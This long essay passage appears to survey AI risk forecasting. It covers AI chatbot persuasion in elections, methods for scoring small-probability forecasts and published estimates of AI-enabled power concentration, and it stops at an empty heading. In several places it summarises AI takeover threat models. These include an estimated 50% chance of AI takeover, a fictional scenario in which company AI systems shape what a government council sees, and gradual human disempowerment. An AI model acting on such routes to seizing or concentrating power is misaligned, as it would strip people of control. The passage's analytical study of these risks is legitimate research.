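These results weaken part of the case against worrying about AI in elections. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people are very hard to convince of false claims from the other side. But 48 percent of the participants who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The experiment was about policies, not false stories, so both findings can be true. AI could also remove the expense of human conversation (the canvassers cost £140 an hour), whereas expense mattered little for fake videos.

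### Why a persuasive chatbot may not change an election

The participants were paid to take part and could not easily ignore the argument. A campaign, by contrast, has to find voters who will spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, and those most willing may already support it. People can also agree with a policy without changing their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland, about 10 points, possibly because Americans already had firmer opinions of their candidates.

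The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation to the charity.

In an election with 10 million voters, a campaign that got 2 percent of them to complete a conversation would reach 200,000 people. Suppose each point of attitude change made 1 percent of those people switch from the rival candidate, which is a generous assumption. If the conversations took place months before the election, 3,800 people would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 7,600 votes, or 0.08 percent of the total. Conversations on the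 last day would move it by about 0.5 percent.

An effect of either size could decide a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But if the rival campaign used an equally good chatbot on as many voters, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

This cancellation requires both sides to have equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind a chatbot could decide which positions it argues for, and hundreds of millions of people already use such systems every week. An AI company would therefore not have to find an audience the way a campaign does. This would make control of the AI by a few people (premise 2) more dangerous for elections, although cheap persuasion could also help small groups compete with richer rivals.

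### How to judge old warnings

To find out whether a warning prevented the harm it predicted, a forecaster can check whether anyone acted on it and what happened where nobody did. Without this comparison, people can claim every false alarm as a success. Congress acted on the warnings about the National Data Center, but Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 1912 American bill, never enacted, that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. The bill failed in the Senate, and retouched photographs did not ruin public life, so the warning behind it seems to have been exaggerated.

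If a disaster does not happen, that single outcome is weak evidence against a warning that gave it a low probability. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and it does not happen. The first person gave this outcome a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so it favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1. It would take about 24 independent cases like this to favour the second person by a ratio of 10.

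Famous warnings are also a biased sample. Suppose 10 of 200 warnings about technology came true, and writers remember 8 of those 10 but only 12 of the 190 false alarms. Then 40 percent of the remembered warnings came true, compared with 5 percent of all warnings. A critic of alarmism who remembers mostly false alarms will make the opposite mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan list several failed predictions about AI and misinformation, but such a list can't show how often warnings fail. The four cases here are also well known, so a forecaster should not turn them into a base rate. A better sample would include every warning that witnesses gave at a set of legislative hearings chosen before anyone checked which warnings came true.

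A warning can be right about the mechanism even if its predicted date passes. Someone who predicted in 1966 that the government would link citizens' records within ten years could have been wrong about the date but right that the government had an incentive to link them. A missed date should still lower confidence in the warning somewhat, and a forecaster who keeps moving the date should have to explain what caused the delay.

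### Writing a warning that others can score

The World Economic Forum did not say what event would prove its warning right or wrong. Gallagher's warning was also too vague to score, but he could have written it in a form that others could check. The probabilities and thresholds in this checkable version are invented.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Federal agencies link tax, health and police records on at least 10 million named citizens |
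| Deadline | 31 December 1976 |
| Who decides | The head of Congress's audit office, after inspecting agency records |
| Probability if Congress passes no new privacy law | 50% |
| Probability if it passes one | 10% |
| Next step, if the event happens | Within ten years, officials use the linked records against political opponents: 20% |

The separate row for the next step would let a reviewer give credit for predicting that records would be linked, even if the political abuse never came. The forecaster should also say in advance what would weaken the argument, such as agencies declining to link records when the law allowed it. Dated revisions should appear next to the original forecast.

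The event needs careful wording. "AI changes the result of an election" is almost impossible to verify, because nobody can rerun the election without AI. A forecaster could instead predict that a court in a democracy will annul a national election by 2030 and cite AI-generated content as a main reason. Without the word "main", the Romanian ruling of 2024 might count.

Congress passed a privacy law in 1974, so a reviewer would score only the 10 percent forecast, which assumed such a law. The 50 percent forecast, which assumed no law, would go unscored even though it justified passing one. The best indirect evidence about it would come from similar countries that passed no such law.

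## How small probabilities are elicited and scored

Reviewers can score any forecast that names a clear event and a deadline, but they need many scores to learn whether a forecaster is good. They have thousands of scores for questions about ordinary elections and economic growth, few for events with a chance of about 1 percent, and none for lock-in.

### What Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Specialists struggled to forecast better than experts from other fields or a simple extrapolation of past frequencies.

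The original results showed that accuracy fell as events became more distant, but they covered only about five years, so they could not show that longer forecasts are useless. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the conclusion many readers drew, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

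From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a tournament in which five university teams forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and had them work together. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training made volunteers 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those who had none.

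### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Most of the tournament questions closed within a year. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked a few dozen people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he added questions about which borders would change. The last outcomes were not known until 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues graded the forecasts mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

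Brier score = (*f* − *x*)².

Here *f* is the forecast, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other participants 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than other participants (0.097 against 0.092). Errors grew with time on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years.

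Specialists in one field showed some foresight over a quarter of a century. But the nuclear result depends on just three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

The forecasts are also nearly useless as evidence about small probabilities. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if they felt the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent. About 65 percent of the answers were zero, which might have meant 4 percent or one in a million.

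Participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. A constant yearly risk of 1 percent becomes 63 percent over a century. Someone who gives 1 percent for next year and 5 percent for the century either expects the risk to fall steeply or has miscalculated. In the 1988 and 1997 data, most people who gave 10 percent or more for the first five years gave estimates that were too low for the later periods, as if they had stayed close to their first number. A forecaster can catch this error by giving estimates for several periods and comparing them.

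### Why skill on one-year questions may not carry over

Superforecasters get frequent feedback and revise their forecasts as news comes in, but someone who assigns a probability to an event in 2100 will get no feedback in time to learn from it.

Short-term questions also favor forecasters who expect little to change, because most governments and borders survive any given year. That expectation is less useful over fifty years, especially when the question is whether a new technology will end a long period of stability. The superforecasters who gave Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI a 1 percent probability had earned their reputation on short-term questions.

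A long-range forecast may be impossible to check even after its deadline has passed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that an agency that measures something reliably today may no longer do so by then. This is a particular problem for forecasts of authoritarian rule, because anyone who seized power would control the statistics office and perhaps the courts that were meant to settle the question.

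### Telling 1 percent from 0.1 percent

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probability. If an event's real chance is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *p*. But squaring a small error makes it much smaller, so mistakes about rare events add little to the Brier score.

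The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not, so lower is again better. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Tetlock and colleagues changed every zero to 1 percent before using this score.

Suppose many unrelated events each have a true probability of 1 percent. One forecaster always says 1 percent, and another always says 0.1 percent.

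| | Brier, 1% forecast | Brier, 0.1% forecast | Logarithmic, 1% forecast | Logarithmic, 0.1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Event does not happen | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Expected score | 0.009900 | 0.009981 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The expected Brier scores differ by only 0.000081, or less than 1 percent, although one forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten. That forecaster also scores better on every question where the event doesn't happen. In a set of 100 questions, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the worse forecaster gets the better overall score.

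The gap between the two Brier scores has a standard deviation across questions of about 0.0018, 22 times the average gap. A reviewer would need roughly (2 × 22)², or about 2,000, resolved questions for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

A reviewer who only wants to choose between these two forecasters can do it faster by counting events. The chance of two or more events in 300 questions is about 80 percent if the real rate is 1 percent, but only about 4 percent if it is 0.1 percent. With one question a year about each of forty rich democracies, 300 questions would take seven and a half years. Choosing between the forecasters would take much longer if one shock could end several of these democracies together.

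Under the logarithmic score, the 0.1 percent forecaster's expected penalty is 25 percent higher than the other forecaster's. This gives people a better reason to think carefully about small probabilities, but it doesn't solve the lack of events, and the overconfident 0.1 percent forecaster still scores better whenever none of the 100 events happens.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasts that gave a very low probability to an event that then happens. In 1997, specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5 percent that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, while the other participants gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21 across the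 10-year and 25-year forecasts, compared with 2.63 for the others.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether experts and superforecasters could settle their differences about human extinction by arguing. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed the two groups. They read another team's forecasts and arguments before giving their final answers.

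FRI could not pay people for accuracy about the year 2100, so it offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 percent. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the median estimate for extinction was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

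Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. Practical problems also contributed. One participant recalled that replies to written comments often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory.

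The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, about half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed through months of debate may have been more worried about existential risk than others in their professions.

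Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general, which no fact about AI would resolve.

### What the short-range questions showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how forecasters scored on them. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

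Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6 percent.

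This should lower our confidence in superforecasters' views of AI, but it does not show that the experts understood technology better in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. The four AI results are also related to one another, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be.

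Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so there is no basis yet for settling the argument over extinction by trusting the forecasters with the best scores. More questions will close in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

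*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, was more cautious, saying in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The two views are compatible, because the best available forecasts may still be poor.

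### Odds and familiar risks

People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight, a problem FRI describes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The format of the question can also change the answer.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, FRI asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as odds of "1 in" some number and asked others for a percentage. The median answer was 1 in 15 million among those who gave odds, about a million times lower than among those who gave percentages. A person choosing a percentage thinks first of numbers between 1 and 99, and may write 1 or 5 to mean "very unlikely".

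The version with odds also listed familiar chances, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. These examples may have lowered the answers on their own. A survey would have to vary the odds format and the examples separately to measure how much each contributed to the difference. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, since they have more practice with probabilities or already hold considered views. But even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller than in the public survey, their answers would still differ by a factor of a thousand between the two versions.

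Odds can also make risks look larger. Health researchers have found that people perceive a risk of "1 in 200" as higher than one of "5 in 1,000", though the two are equal. This finding is about how people read risks stated by someone else, but it is another reason not to treat any one format as neutral.

Asking a forecaster the same question in both formats, or asking whether an AI-enabled coup is more likely than death by lightning, is a good check on consistency. A forecaster who answers "1 percent" in one format and "1 in 50,000" in the other does not have a stable estimate. But a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong, and the lightning comparison helps only because insurers and doctors have counted lightning deaths. In September 2025, FRI still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

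If forecasters have a known bias, a reviewer can correct for it. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows experts' median forecasts next to versions adjusted for pessimism. This kind of adjustment can improve forecasts of events similar to those in the experts' track record. But it could make a correct warning about an unprecedented event look exaggerated.

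### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring allows forecasts to be scored without knowing the outcome. FRI's researchers pay each forecaster according to how well they predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes this method for dangers whose outcome comes too late to reward anyone. In an earlier experiment on questions that did resolve, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for being right.

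The experiment shows that the payments can make people work carefully on ordinary questions, but it can't show that the method gives correct probabilities for a dictatorship lasting centuries. If the real chance is 1 percent but forecasters all expect each other to say 0.1 percent, each earns most by saying 0.1 percent. Someone with good evidence for the higher number then loses money by reporting it.

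In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. One explanation is that they had better judgment. Another is that people with unusual opinions tend to overestimate how many others share them, which makes them bad at this task whether or not they are right. The second explanation has some support, since Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

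### Conditional trees

Another approach is to find earlier events that would change forecasters' estimates. In a conditional tree, forecasters start with a distant outcome and choose yes-or-no questions that will resolve much sooner. For each question, they estimate the chance of a yes, and how likely the distant outcome would be after a yes and after a no. FRI described the method in a 2024 report, *Conditional Trees*. The most useful questions would change the final estimate a lot and have a real chance of being answered either yes or no.

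In a hypothetical example, two people forecast whether there will be an AI-enabled coup in a rich democracy by 2060. To do so, they use the question of whether, by 2030, some army will let one commander direct a large autonomous force without human operators.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of a coup after a yes | 3.5% | 1% |
| Risk of a coup after a no | 0.5% | 0.05% |
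| Overall risk of a coup today | 2% | about 0.1% |

Each forecaster's overall risk estimate must equal the average of their two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance they give each answer. For the worried forecaster, that is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 percent. The two forecasters' estimates now differ by a factor of about twenty. They would differ by a factor of 3.5 after a yes and ten after a no, so either answer would leave them closer together in 2030. This is possible because they disagree about the chance of a yes. If they agreed on it, neither could expect the answer to bring their risk estimates closer in percentage points, unless it moved one of them more than the other.

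In 2030 a reviewer could score the first row of the table and check whether each person made the promised change. This check stops people from explaining away bad news. The figures for a coup could not be tested until 2060, and those that assumed the answer that did not come true could never be tested.

FRI has used conditional questions to study how AI could affect biological risk. It asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert thought certain AI milestones would raise the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, and that safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA could bring it back to nearly 0.3 percent. If an expert's numbers are all too high by the same factor, the fivefold increase may still be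 about right. A government choosing safeguards can use that ratio even if it distrusts both percentages, but it needs the percentages to decide how much to spend.

Conditional questions also require forecasters to agree on what would count as evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions. If two people make nearly the same predictions for the next ten years but disagree about the next eighty, most questions that resolve soon won't narrow their disagreement.

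## Published estimates of AI-enabled power concentration

Very few people have published a probability that AI will put a small group in control of everyone else. Their estimates range from under 1 percent to over 50 percent, and no two are for the same event.

### The Forethought estimate

The most detailed estimate appeared on 26 November 2026 in a post by the user nonplus, published in Forethought's newsletter. *Paths to extreme power concentration* puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimate therefore excludes worlds in which AI itself takes over and worlds in which superintelligence doesn't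 arrive this century.

Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for more than half of the estimated risk. In one of the two largest routes, an autocratic state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent. This estimate is low mainly because a government can notice when one of its own companies is growing too strong and stop it.

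The two largest routes face nearly opposite obstacles. An autocrat already controls the army and the courts at home but has to catch up with American AI companies and then dominate other states. A president allied with one of those companies starts with the best technology but has to deal with judges, legislators, military officers and the next election. The alliance also removes the obstacle a company would face alone, which is a government that wants to stop it. A company may refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but a president can look for a more willing supplier.

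If the routes do not overlap, the company-only routes make up about a third of the total. Safeguards that stopped all of them would still leave a risk of about 15 percent.

The author combined gut estimates with a simple model to get these numbers, and describes the ranges as wide. The model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a forecaster's numbers consistent with one another, but it can't make the inputs more accurate.

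The limit of 25 people matters most for the autocracy route. The Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party appointed in 2022 had 24 members, while its Central Committee had 205 full members. If China came to dominate the world through AI and the Politburo made the decisions, the outcome would count as power concentration. It might not count if the leaders still needed the Central Committee's support, though the other eight billion people would have equally little say either way.

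### From a conditional to an overall probability

The unconditional probability of this outcome is the 23 percent multiplied by the probability that its conditions hold. The table's values for those conditions are illustrative.

| View of the conditions | Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, given superintelligence | Both conditions | Multiplied by 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 90% | 80% | 72% | 17% |
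| Mixed | 70% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| Both unlikely | 40% | 25% | 10% | 2% |

Three people could accept everything in the Forethought post and still differ more than sevenfold about the result.

The alignment column is more disputed than the other. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures on the subject, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. An AI takeover would mean alignment had failed, so his estimate implies at most about a 50% chance of solving alignment under those conditions. He hopes for a more careful approach but expects the risk to stay very high even with realistic policies.

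A higher chance of solving alignment increases the product in the last column. If the chance of superintelligence is 70 percent, raising the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 percent increases the product from 8 to 13 percent. The same change also makes it much less likely that AI takes power from everyone, including would-be dictators, so the increase doesn't make alignment research harmful.

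The product is also only part of the total. A few people might gain control with AI that falls short of superintelligence, or with AI that is only partly aligned. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar replies to a commenter that dangerous concentration may not require superintelligence. If *c* is the probability that both conditions hold and *r* is the risk when they do not, the full probability is

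0.23 × *c* + *r* × (1 − *c*).

In the mixed case, where *c* is 35 percent, the total would be about 9 percent if *r* is 2 percent and about 15 percent if *r* is 10 percent. The Forethought estimate is conditional, so it cannot provide a value for *r*.

### The MIT study

In June 2026, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a study of 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. According to the Australian trade publication IDM, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025.

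The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks, including power centralisation, more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The researchers also modelled a scenario in which governments and companies adopted cost-effective safeguards. Every risk was lower in that scenario, but power centralisation was one of five that stayed above 10 percent. Under many risk management frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is intolerable.

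These numbers are hard to interpret because the panel's definition of a catastrophe covers events of very different severity. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. American regulators value a life at over $10 million when assessing safety rules, so by their standard a million deaths are at least a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

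A company that dominated the AI market and overcharged its customers by $100 billion would therefore count as a case of power centralisation, even if every election stayed free. An expert who answered 15 percent for power centralisation could have meant 14 percent for monopoly prices and 1 percent for the end of democracy, or the reverse. A government deciding whether to strengthen its competition authority or its constitutional court would need to know how the estimate was divided between the two outcomes.

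Two calculations suggest that many experts had the milder harms in mind. If 18 independent risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one is 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, which would lower that figure, but it is still hard to believe that so many experts thought civilisation was in such immediate danger. If a 10 percent risk from power centralisation recurred every five years until 2100, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 79 percent, several times the Forethought estimate, even though that estimate assumes superintelligence.

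The experts rated power centralisation among the most severe of the 24 risks, and 23.5 percent of them put it among their top three concerns. Only the category of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen more often, by 26.8 percent. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 percent, so power centralisation was chosen about twice as often as it would have been by chance. However, more than three-quarters of the panel left it out of their top three.

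### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035 and published the results on 30 July 2026. Forty-six percent expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI, 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to, and few chose anything in between.

These figures are shares of people, and they give little information about how likely each outcome is. For example, the same survey result, with 46 percent expecting concentration, could come from a group whose average probability for it was 28 percent or 68 percent. The average would be 28 percent if those who expected concentration each thought it 55 percent likely and the others each thought it 5 percent likely, and 68 percent if the two estimates were 95 and 45 percent.

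The question also concerns premise 2, that a few people control capable AI, and not what they do with it. CFR attributes the split to two views of the technology. One group expects better AI to keep requiring larger models and more computing power, which only a few organisations can afford. The other expects new methods or chips to make advanced AI small and cheap. Knowledge of foreign policy doesn't help much in choosing between these views.

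The experts' knowledge was more relevant to their judgments about institutions. Only 5 percent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and 75 percent expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments. Their main concerns included regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. These answers are relevant to whether checks would fail (premise 3), but a successful coup would require much more than weak regulators.

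### The 80,000 Hours profile

Hadshar published the profile of extreme power concentration in April 2025 and updated it that December. The profile calls some of the mechanisms behind the risk "decently likely" and gives the problem the highest priority. That ranking can't be converted into a probability, because it also depends on how few people work on the problem and how much they could achieve. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, so even a fairly unlikely danger could have ranked highly.

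The profile includes a fictional scenario that shows why outcomes are hard to classify. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI automates its own research. The government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a secret nine-member council and gives Apex three seats. By 2035, the executives of Apex and a second company control what the other members see, because the council relies on the two companies' AI systems for advice. Nobody has staged a coup, and the government still exists.

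The scenario would probably count as control by fewer than 25 people. But forecasters might disagree about whether to classify it as an alliance between a government and a company or as a company fooling its government. It would not appear in Powell and Thyne's data on coups.

Hadshar describes two ways to reach this outcome without force. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its leaders would have less reason to care about voters. If most people could no longer find out what was going on, they could not organise against it. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, calls concentration of power the largest category of AI risk in the long run and similarly warns that people could lose their influence while elections continue. He gives no probability either.

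### The numbers side by side

The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives the highest published estimate, a more than 50 percent chance that stable autocracy is the default result of current trends. The estimate relies on a simulation in which the time to prevent this runs out around 2027. The author expects parts of the post to be wrong and asks readers to challenge the model's assumptions. One person's simulation deserves much less weight than a large survey, but it extends the range of published estimates.

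| Source | Outcome | Condition | Time horizon | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus, for Forethought | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence arrives and researchers solve alignment | Superintelligence this century | One author's judgment and a simple model | About 23% |
| MIT study, as reported by IDM | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | Cost-effective safeguards | By 2030 | Delphi panel of 272 experts | Above 10% |
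| CFR | Only a few actors can develop the most advanced AI | None | 2035 | Survey of 350 experts | 46% of respondents expect it |
| Hadshar | A very small group makes all the important decisions | None | None | Qualitative argument | Highest priority, no probability |
| 80,000 Hours on stable totalitarianism | A totalitarian regime lasts for many millennia or forever | None | Next century | Three guesses multiplied | About 0.3% |
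| Caplan | A totalitarian world government lasts at least a thousand years | None | Emerges within a thousand years | One author's guess | 5% |
| LessWrong post | Stable autocracy | Current trends continue | None | Simulation and one author's judgment | Above 50% |
| Christiano | AI systems take over | Companies build AI as fast and easily as possible | None | One expert's judgment | About 50% |

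### Differences that come from definitions

Hadshar's forum post lists several ways that people worried about concentrated power differ in what they mean by it. Some include only rule by one person or a handful, while others would include hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some count an AI takeover as a form of concentration, since nearly everyone loses power either way.

Counting AI takeover as power concentration can change an estimate more than any argument about politics. In the mixed case, a small group gains control in 8 percent of all worlds, and superintelligence arrives without a solution to alignment in another 35 percent. If AI took over in half of that 35 percent, the combined figure would be about 26 percent. Two forecasters who agree completely about what will happen could therefore quote 8 percent and 26 percent because only one of them counts AI takeover.

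People may also lose power without any small group gaining it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. If AI does most of the work, competition would push companies and states to rely on people less and less. Human influence could disappear this way even if nobody plotted to take it. Kulveit and colleagues consider this risk substantial, but the Forethought estimate would not count it unless fewer than 25 people ended up in charge. Stead and Hobbs's definition would also exclude it, because it requires that a single actor or small group disempower the majority.

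The estimates also differ on whether the outcome must be harmful. The MIT definition requires serious damage, while the Forethought estimate covers control by any group of fewer than 25 people, however they treat others. A commenter on Hadshar's post argues that such rulers would soon have more wealth than they could enjoy, and that even a little altruism would then lead them to spend much of it on other people. Someone who believes this might accept the 23 percent estimate without considering the outcome a catastrophe.

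### Differences that come from who answered

Most of the probabilities in the table come from people who chose to write or lecture about the danger. People who think a danger is negligible seldom estimate its probability, so the published numbers are probably too high. The MIT panel was broader, with members from universities, companies, governments and civil society, but experts on AI risk may still be more worried than the average AI researcher.

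None of these estimates comes from superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, experts' median estimate of human extinction from AI was about eight times as high as superforecasters'. If the gap were the same for power concentration, switching from one group to the other would change the estimate more than most arguments about the routes to power concentration and the obstacles to it.

### Real disagreements

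Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition, including whether a company could overpower its own government. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. She expects every country's armed forces to become wholly dependent on AI, because only AI could defend against other countries' AI. A government might then need a company's systems to restrain that company, and the main obstacle described in the Forethought post would be much weaker.

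Cotra also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. While that continues, a government can use one company's AI against another, which supports the low estimate for routes that involve only companies. The two authors' disagreement therefore depends largely on whether one company will pull far ahead once AI automates AI research.

People also disagree about whether wealth alone could give one company or country control. According to Hadshar, no company now earns as much as 1 percent of world output. If a company started at 1 percent and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would take about 20 years to produce more than the rest of the world combined, which would give competitors and tax authorities time to respond. Control through wealth becomes much more plausible if growth is several times faster.

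A commenter on Hadshar's post thinks AI will favour huge organisations, because copies of one system can work together without the usual coordination problems. Hadshar doubts this. She argues that many specialised systems might do better than one general system, and that an organisation running on copies of a single AI would be less inventive and more likely to have the same fault everywhere. She adds that even large advantages of scale would not put one country ahead if its rivals had equally good AI.

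The gap between the Forethought estimate and 80,000 Hours' figure for stable totalitarianism is also partly real. If the necessary technology exists, 80,000 Hours' other two factors put the risk at about 1.3 percent. That is about 18 times lower than the 23 percent, which is roughly comparable because it also assumes the technology exists. Both could be right if only one small ruling group in 18 imposed a totalitarian system that lasted for millennia. But they also seem to disagree about how well rivals could resist. 80,000 Hours chose a low chance of success partly because it expected other countries to resist, while nonplus considers an autocracy overtaking the democracies one of the most likely routes.

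### Why an average would mean nothing

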